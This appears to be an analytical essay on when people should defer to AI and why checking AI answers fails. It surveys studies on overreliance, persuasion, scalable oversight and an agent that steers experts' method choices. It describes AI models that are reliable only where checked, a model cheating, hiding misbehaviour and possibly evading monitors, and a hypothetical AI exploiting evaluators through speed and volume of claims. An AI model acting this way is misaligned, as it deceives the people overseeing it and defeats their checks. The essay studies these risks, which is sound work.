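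A question is *checkable* if someone can establish the answer without relying on the AI. An AI's track record comes only from checkable questions, but evaluators have most reason to defer on uncheckable ones. They must therefore assume that an AI that does well on checkable questions will also do well on uncheckable ones.

It is often reasonable to trust human experts on claims that can't be checked because they have a good record on claims that can. In Goldman's account, a novice infers from the record that the expert has a store of information and a method for applying it. An astronomer whose eclipse predictions keep coming true presumably uses the same physics for eclipses that nobody alive will see.

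An AI's reliability on checkable questions is weaker evidence of its reliability on uncheckable ones if it was trained differently on the two. Developers can reward the AI for correct answers when they know them, but otherwise they may have to reward answers they approve of, which can teach the AI to be persuasive instead of correct. Checkable questions may also be easier, because they tend to have definite answers and the AI may have trained on many similar ones.

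In some domains, an evaluator may have no relevant record by which to judge an AI. *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020) calls a domain a *cognitive island* if only experts can evaluate experts there. Non-experts have no test for expertise in such a domain, and it isn't linked to another domain that has one. Ethics may be an example. An AI's record in chemistry would give an evaluator little reason to accept its view of when lying is wrong.

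Uncheckable questions also create a difficulty for Lange's rule that users should withhold deference on claims outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI. If these questions form a separate domain, nobody can validate the AI on them, so users should never defer. If they belong to the same domain as similar checkable questions, users may defer, but only by assuming that the AI's record on the checkable questions carries over to the rest. *Epistemic Deference to AI* requires continuing reliability checks, but these too can cover only the questions that someone can check.

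### Two sources with the same record

Suppose the evaluator thinks the AI is one of two kinds of source. A *sincere* source is right 90% of the time on every kind of question. A *selective* source is also right 90% of the time on checkable questions, but only 20% of the time on other questions. The evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is sincere and a 10% chance that it is selective.

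By Bayes' theorem, the evaluator should multiply the odds of sincerity by

P(the record | the AI is sincere) / P(the record | the AI is selective).

Both kinds of AI do equally well on checkable questions, so this ratio is 1 for any record and the odds stay at nine to one. Ten thousand correct answers would show that the AI can answer checkable questions, but wouldn't make it any more likely that the AI is sincere.

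The evaluator may still be right to defer. On questions the evaluator can't check, the AI's expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, while the evaluator's is 70%. Deferring is more accurate on average as long as the evaluator is more than about 71% confident that the AI is sincere. This is a serious point in favour of the accuracy view, because the evaluator doesn't have to rule out the selective source.

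An evaluator who keeps judging uncheckable claims can also learn whether the AI is sincere or selective from how often they disagree with it, as they could with an AI that might be guessing. Philip Kitcher calls assessing a source by one's own opinions *direct calibration*. The evaluator would disagree with a sincere AI on 34% of uncheckable claims and with a selective one on 62%. If they disagreed on 12 of 20 claims, the chance that the AI is selective would rise from 10% to about 64%. If they disagreed on only 7, it would fall below 1%.

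But the calculation assumes that the evaluator is 70% reliable on uncheckable questions, and that figure, too, comes from checkable ones. It also assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the evaluator's. If the AI's false answers fit the evaluator's misconceptions, the two will agree, and the evaluator will become more confident that the AI is sincere.

### When someone gains from the errors

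The selective source's errors may not be random. An AI trained for approval might be wrong mostly where people prefer a false answer to the true one. Someone who controls a source could also make it give wrong answers where those benefit them, much as a predatory expert can be honest about everything except the harm he is doing.

Unequal stakes alone don't make deference a mistake. Even if the selective source were wrong about every claim that mattered, an evaluator who deferred would expect to be wrong on 19% of those claims (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%), compared with 30% if they judged alone.

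The comparison changes if the mistakes are all in the same direction. A firm has to decide how much it owes on 1,000 invoices that it can't verify, and each mistake is £100 too high or too low. An evaluator who judges alone makes about 300 mistakes, which mostly cancel out, so the total is usually wrong by less than £3,500. Deferring to the AI nearly halves the expected number of mistakes, to 170, but there is a 10% chance that the AI is selective and makes 800. If those all favour the supplier, the firm overpays by £80,000, so the expected overpayment from deferring is £8,000.

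Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure when someone gains from the errors. Average loss is better because it reflects how large the errors are and whether they add up. Even average loss may not be enough for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £50,000. If the firm deferred, it would accept a 10% chance of bankruptcy to avoid mistakes it could easily have survived.

The 10% may also change. Training on approval favours sincerity only while evaluators judge uncheckable claims for themselves. A developer who uses the 83% average to justify full deference may therefore end up with an AI for which the average would be lower.

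### Evidence that could tell the sources apart

The two sources differ only on questions that seem impossible to check, so useful evidence has to come from how the AI answers those questions or how it was made.

Some uncheckable questions become checkable later, as in Goldman's eclipse example. If the AI answered them with no sign that this would happen, a selective source would be right on only 20% of them, compared with 90% for a sincere one. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the AI is sincere by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Unannounced checks work the same way. Someone makes the effort to settle a few questions that had seemed too difficult to check, and compares the results with the AI's answers.

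Both kinds of evidence depend on whether a selective source can tell which answers people will check. The table is based on the assumptions that such a source is right 90% of the time when it can tell and 20% of the time when it can't, and that the evaluator starts out 90% confident that the source is sincere.

| Share of checks that a selective source recognises | Each correct answer multiplies the odds of sincerity by | Chance of sincerity after ten correct answers |
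|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | over 99.99% |
| Half | 1.6 | 99.9% |
| Nine in ten | 1.08 | 95% |
| All | 1 | 90% |

Unannounced checks can therefore be strong evidence even if a selective source recognises half of them, but they become weak if it recognises nearly all. This is a realistic possibility, since METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol and reasoning about the evaluation environment. Ground truth that emerges later is harder for the source to anticipate, but it may come too late, for example after the firm has paid the invoices. Neither kind of evidence helps with questions whose answers nobody will establish.

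An evaluator can use evidence about how developers trained an AI, or about what happens inside it, without knowing the right answers. If the developer never rewarded the AI for approval on uncheckable questions, the evaluator has reason to start with better odds than nine to one. A model's written reasoning before it answers may also show whether it treats questions differently when it expects a check. METR credits OpenAI for not training against this reasoning, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions.

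METR was somewhat reassured by how GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected relevant incidents when monitoring its internal use of the model. This suggests to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

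The more often selective sources show warning signs, the more the absence of those signs should reassure the evaluator. If monitoring raised an alarm for about 60% of selective sources and 5% of sincere ones, the absence of an alarm would multiply the odds of sincerity by 0.95/0.40, raising the evaluator's confidence from 90% to about 96%. If selective sources had learned to set off the alarm no more often than sincere ones, its absence would not change the evaluator's confidence. Repeating the same monitoring adds less than the first result did, because a selective source that escaped detection once would probably escape again for the same reason.

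Evaluators rarely have this kind of evidence. METR thinks checking whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

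An evaluator who wants to know whether the AI is sincere has to decide whether to believe the people who examined it. Levy argues that Goldman's criteria work only by letting people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If that is right, METR's findings can help an evaluator who has good reason to trust METR, but they can't supply that reason.

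## Whether people's trust follows reliability

If people trusted each AI only as much as its reliability warranted, an AI could gain trust only by becoming more reliable, and nobody would have much reason to object. Trust could follow reliability in two ways. People might trust reliable AI systems more than unreliable ones, and they might trust a given AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. Psychologists have tested both with members of the public who, though not professional evaluators, had to decide whether to adopt an AI's answers.

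### Correct and faulty advice from one chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short rationale each time.

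Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. If the evaluator in the running case deferred on two-thirds of the claims, they would approve 90% of correct answers and 77% of wrong ones, similar to the participants' rates.

The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates how much people deferred, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot is more informative. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% right when it had the wrong one. Both figures include questions on which they never consulted it.

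Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and those who happened to face more faulty advice weren't significantly less confident. But nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they could notice the chatbot's errors only by solving the questions themselves. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its faulty advice, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it.

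### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Evaluators who recognise that a question is beyond them can leave it to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers, and almost all of them were wrong.

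In the first two experiments, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. The later experiments also recorded how many of the six questions people got right. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

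| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second to last but one (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Last but one (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Last (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

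In the experiment with 812 people, those without the AI or any money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, and those with the AI rated theirs at 76. In the experiment with 843 people, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question. Based on those payments, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost half a cent because they declined more often.

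The researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong, so their results don't show whether access to an AI makes people more or less accurate on average. Suppose the AI is right about nine questions in ten, and people with access to it get 90% of those right and 10% of the rest. They would then be right 82% of the time, and a confidence of 76 would be slightly too low. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct.

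On these film questions, people clearly showed *overreliance*: they accepted the AI's answers more often than its reliability warranted. They may have had good reason to trust AI on other subjects and carried that trust over to one on which it had almost no information. They would have struggled to follow Lange's rule against deferring outside a validated domain, because they had no obvious way to tell that they had left it.

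### Whether a poor record lowers trust

On the evidence view, people should trust an AI less after seeing it do badly. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether they do, using everyday moral dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online.

In their second experiment, 490 participants judged a dilemma and then had three exchanges with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to give useful advice to some participants and useless advice to others. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Both groups then got the same sensible advice about their original dilemma and judged that dilemma again.

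Participants rated the useful adviser at 38 and the useless one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, but the two advisers' final advice did not differ significantly in how far it changed participants' judgments. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with 189 people, identical advice was equally persuasive whether it was labelled as coming from GPT-4o or a human philosopher, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

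The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons that AdviceAI gave for taking the selfish option. A recommendation that merely restated the dilemma moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and one with good reasons was no more persuasive. Absurd reasons, including one about laptops becoming sentient, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

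That may be right, but the experiments allow another explanation. Participants who had seen useless advice then got a recommendation with good reasons, so the reasons could have persuaded them despite the poor record. Participants who got a recommendation without reasons had seen useful advice from the same AI, so they could have been relying on its good record. Nobody got a recommendation without reasons from an adviser with a poor record, which would have been the clearest test of whether people defer regardless of reliability.

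The dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so people might pay more attention to an adviser's record when a question is factual. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of measuring trust with questionnaires, because people can say they trust an AI less and follow its advice just as often.

### Persuasiveness without accuracy

An AI's persuasiveness would be less worrying if the most persuasive answers were also the most accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) with 76,977 UK adults. Each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues.

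Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The AI drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This made open models about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it had much less effect on commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. The method is similar to rewarding an AI for approval, except that it rewards changes of opinion.

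After checking 466,769 claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This suggests that people treat a large number of facts as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, though it doesn't prove that the false claims themselves were persuasive. That inference is usually sensible when the speaker is a person, since someone who can cite 25 facts about pensions probably knows a lot about them, but a language model can produce 25 claims about anything.

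*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

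When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over those who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could say in the time available. A long explanation from an AI may influence an evaluator in the same way, and the researchers mention the risk that an AI with bad aims could sway the people who audit it. Knowledge of the subject helps a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less informed ones.

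### Reasoning on display

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Chatbots often show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that showing the steps encourages people to defer for bad reasons. They base this argument on earlier research and ran no experiment.

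In their view, a phrase such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" makes a model look like a person thinking through a problem, and so like something that could be trusted with a judgment. People will defer to it only if they also believe that it knows better than they do, and the authors accept that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They worry that the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer, so people who find the steps convincing may be wrong to trust the answer more.

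Lack and colleagues compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner can compare each prediction with the actual time, and soon learns how far to trust it. People seldom check a chatbot this way. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people click through from Google's AI summaries to the sources.

The moral-advice experiments count somewhat against the paper's argument, because good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, although people rated the adviser who gave them as more trustworthy. The experiments also point to a drawback of the paper's proposal to discourage people from asking models for reasons. Absurd reasons put people off bad advice, which couldn't have happened if the AI had kept its reasons hidden. But this protection works only when bad answers come with visibly bad reasons. Shaw and Nave's chatbot also gave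 a rationale for its wrong answers, and participants usually followed those answers.

### What brings trust closer to reliability

The best evidence that people can do better comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The table compares this group with participants in the other conditions, including some in the second experiment who had only 30 seconds per question.

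| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

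Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on how well people told correct advice from faulty advice, but payment and feedback together had a large effect. The researchers didn't test payment and feedback separately, so either might account for most of that effect.

With feedback, people followed the chatbot's correct advice slightly more often and its faulty advice much less often. If they had only learned that the chatbot was often wrong, they should have followed all of its advice less. Its errors came at random, so people couldn't use its record to predict which answer would be wrong next. They must have become more selective by thinking harder about the questions. On a question that everyone answered without the chatbot, payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64%. This supports the independence view, since the improvement was mainly in people's own judgment rather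 than in their ability to assess the AI.

Even this much selectivity might not help with a more reliable AI. If people were equally selective with 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would reject 42 of its 100 errors but also 70 of its 900 correct answers, so they would do better to adopt every answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time, so people rejected far fewer correct answers for each error they rejected.

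Payment also helped in the film experiments. In one, people asked for advice on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But the AI was almost always wrong, so any loss of trust in it would have looked like an improvement, and the experiments can't show whether people became more discerning or just more sceptical.

Feedback also requires someone to know the right answers, so it is available only on checkable questions. Shaw and Nave suggest that confidence scores or other signs of uncertainty might help too, though they didn't test them. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot's advice was faulty as when it was correct, so their own confidence isn't a good substitute.

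In principle, an AI's warnings could help the evaluator in the running case, but only if they pick out questions on which the evaluator is the better judge. Suppose the AI marks a fifth of its answers "unsure" and is right on 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest, which makes 90% overall. An evaluator who judges the unsure ones independently, getting 70% of them right, and adopts the others will be right 92% of the time. If the AI were right on 75% of its unsure answers, the evaluator would do better to adopt those as well.

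### What an AI could exploit or correct

An AI that gains from being trusted could exploit most of these habits. It could answer before the evaluator has time to think, and fill its replies with more claims than anyone will check. It would have to avoid obviously absurd answers, but a plausible rationale might be enough to get a wrong answer accepted. If the moral-advice results also hold for factual questions, the AI might not need a good track record to be trusted.

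An honest AI could keep its replies short enough to check and admit when it doesn't know something. In the film experiments, people would have had no wrong answer to copy if the AI had said it didn't know what colour the turtle was. The AI could also warn evaluators about the kinds of question it tends to get wrong, though the moral-advice experiments suggest that lowering people's opinion of an AI won't always change what they do.

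Training on approval discourages an AI from admitting ignorance. If evaluators followed faulty advice as often as the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment did, a confident wrong answer would get about 0.8 points on average, while "I don't know" would get none if evaluators approved only answers. To encourage such admissions, a developer would have to reward them, and would need some questions with known answers to check that the AI wasn't using them to avoid hard questions.

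## What deference does to checking in practice

Nobody had asked the people in those experiments to catch the AI's mistakes. Studies of people whose job is to check an AI's work give only limited evidence that they do better, even when they have time to look things up or know the subject well.

### Gains that deference could explain

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker judge evaluate the work of a more capable AI. In an influential early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult questions and a language model to talk to. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information, which sounds like real checking.

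In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation. They suggest that people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's. On questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, longer conversations should have helped.

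A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose each question has four options, the person knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest, and the model is right 60% of the time. The person alone gets 50% right, but with the model they get 73%. The person catches the model's errors only on questions they could already answer. As models improve, their remaining errors will probably fall on questions that few people can answer, so this kind of checking will catch fewer of them.

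The other questions in the study were about long stories that people didn't have time to read in full. People couldn't have known the answers beforehand, and the length of the conversation made no significant difference on these questions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used. Still, the MMLU gains are weak evidence that people can judge a model's answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

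### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people discussed hard two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time and people who talked to it only 69%, so they would have done better to adopt all its answers. Another group also saw the model's arguments for both options and got 73% right, not significantly different from the model alone.

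The main experiment gave people better conditions for checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

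GPT-4's suggested answers were right about 75% of the time. Participants who worked without them ended up 74% accurate, and those who had them ended up 73% accurate. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants with suggestions were no more accurate than if they had adopted every one.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Some increase makes sense when a search finds no problem. Suppose someone thinks each answer is 75% likely to be right, and their research would expose one in five wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find no problem with an answer, their confidence in it should rise to 79%. But their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because the research would expose a fifth of them. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead, so they seem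 to have treated finding nothing as stronger evidence than it was. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be correct.

The research was of some use, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-4's suggestions didn't help, perhaps because an AI that has made a mistake is bad at telling people where to look for it. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

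These models date from 2023, the participants weren't experts, and Recchia and colleagues warn that their results are only weak evidence about more sophisticated methods, such as debates over several rounds. But they knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had done better than showing people a leading model's preferred answer.

Recchia and colleagues cite a broader meta-analysis with similar results, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately showed no overall effect. Working together usually beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, as in the running case, involving people usually lowered accuracy.

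Newer systems can still make professionals more accurate than they would be alone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts decide which suspicious emails are real threats. Analysts who had the agent's verdicts and explanations were 77% more accurate than those who worked without it, and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. Microsoft was testing its own product, but a large gain is plausible when the agent is good. The analysts could have made that gain simply by deferring to the agent. To show that they were also checking it, they would have to outperform the agent working alone.

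### A trial in which neither option was wrong

Experts often have to make choices that no answer key can settle, such as which of two sound statistical methods to use. People tend to assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make these choices themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces a randomised trial of that assumption, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in full in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

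They recruited 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. The analysts had to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend whether to extend the programme to every farm or end it. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). That model is much newer than those in Recchia and colleagues' experiments.

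The task involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options, and then the recommendation. For each one, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

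The table shows how often they chose the option the agent favoured. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages come from a Ukrainian news report, OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
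| How to weight the farms | By production, or each farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

On average, analysts matched the agent's preference on 86% of choices, compared with the 50% we would expect if the agent had no influence. If the choices were independent, about 55% of analysts would have matched all four preferences at that rate, compared with 6% by chance.

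An analyst with no view may reasonably accept a suggestion, but the agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when it favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed modest differences, but it suggests that hiring more experienced evaluators might not be enough.

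Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% of those surveyed considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent had about as much influence on analysts who called the recommendation their own as on those who gave the agent more credit. An organisation that asks its evaluators whether they judged independently may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

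The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. The difference in the main analysis was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that a simpler analysis gave p = 0.037, and that both figures come from one-tailed tests, which are less demanding than two-tailed ones.

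The effect was probably weaker partly because analysts by then had an estimate to compare with the cooperative's stated goal, a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme using only the preferences that the coin flips had assigned for those choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An evaluator who studied only the recommendation would miss much of the agent's influence on it.

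The researchers gave the agent strong preferences so that they could measure the effect, and ordinary agents may influence people less. The trial used one fictional task, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. People may also be harder to influence on questions where they have settled views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot's hidden bias changed attitudes by about one percentage point.

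The agent seems to have been useful too. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. But those 11 had chosen to work that way and had less experience on average, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the agent.

### Persuaded or deferring

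We can't use the accuracy test to judge whether the agent's influence was legitimate, because both options were defensible and following the agent made an analyst neither more nor less accurate. For the same reason, we can't measure overreliance here, which researchers usually define as accepting wrong answers.

TecnoAndroid rightly objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. Suppose the agent persuades an analyst to compare changes over time because the enrolled farms were already more productive before the programme began. Unlike an analyst who had merely deferred, this analyst would still have that reason for the comparison if the agent withdrew its recommendation.

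The trial doesn't establish how many analysts were in each position. Those who repeated the agent's arguments may have found them convincing or needed something to write on the form. A clearer sign of deference would be an analyst recommending a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. The agent's preference appeared to make this 23 percentage points more common, but the result was too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.110). In a future trial, researchers could tell analysts about the coin flips and let them choose again. Those who had been persuaded would have reason to keep their choice, unlike those who had deferred.

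Still, most of the analysts the agent persuaded would probably have accepted the opposite conclusion if the coin had landed the other way. The agent had given them an honest case for one option, but it hadn't chosen that option on its merits. On the evidence view, this resembles an AI that shows a genuine but hand-picked record. Each argument may be sound, but someone who hears only one side can't tell which option has the stronger case.

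The trial also fits Anthropic's warning sign of manipulation, which is influence that the AI wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An agent that said "I am arguing for this method because of a coin flip" would surely have persuaded fewer analysts. The researchers had good reason to hide the assignment, because telling participants would have ruined the experiment.

Someone who wants an analyst's judgment as a second opinion has little reason to care whether the analyst deferred or was persuaded by a one-sided case. If analysts approve whichever option the agent favours 86% of the time, their approval is almost no evidence that the option is better. Two analysts whose agents favoured the same option would agree on about 76% of choices, while two whose agents favoured opposite options would agree on only 24%. This may create a false appearance of consensus. If research teams all use a model with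 the same preferences, a reader who sees them choose the same method may think they reached it independently.

### When the evaluator pushes back

An evaluator who suspects a mistake can question the AI about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

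When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and detail. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them it was making an effort, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it again, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and attempts at rapport. The researchers found that it did this even when its recommendations were wrong.

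A good adviser should defend a correct answer, so an AI that holds its ground isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. But the evaluator needs it to give way more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the AI in the running case withdrew half of its wrong answers when challenged, but only 5% of its correct ones. An answer that survived a challenge would then be about 94% likely to be right, up from 90%. The evaluator would learn nothing from a challenge if the AI always defended its answer or always withdrew it.

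Challenges of the second kind would be a problem for newer models that training has made too agreeable. GPT-4 is an old model, and others may defend their answers less. The transcripts show what GPT-4 wrote under pressure, but they don't show that its replies led the consultants to accept bad recommendations. Still, they show why an evaluator shouldn't count a long, confident defence as a passed check.

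Many people won't push back on an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which ordinary participants argued less when they believed they were talking to an AI, apparently because they thought it couldn't change its mind.

Developers increasingly use AI judges where people would be too slow, but these judges can also defer too much. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can run code and inspect files to decide whether another AI agent has completed a task. When the request included a casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work but thought the agent might have failed, the judges reversed about one in ten of their correct verdicts. In 75% of the cases where a hint made Claude Opus 4.6's verdict wrong, the model had investigated and written down the correct conclusion before giving the verdict the hint suggested. Recchia and colleagues'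 participants, by contrast, often failed to find the evidence they needed.

### Losing the ability to check

The studies so far measure what people do over a few hours or weeks. Deference may do more damage over years, because people who stop working through questions get less practice at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

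Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the machine is doing, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. An evaluator can have the same problem. One who checks 50 answers a day from an AI that is right 90% of the time will see about five errors a day. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, they will see about one every four working weeks. Most of their checks will change nothing, and it is hard to stay attentive through a thousand correct answers to catch the next wrong one.

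The amount of material makes checking harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users face so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a study of its own staff, reported by Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. Evaluators with that much to read have to trust most of the work without reading it, however good their judgment is.

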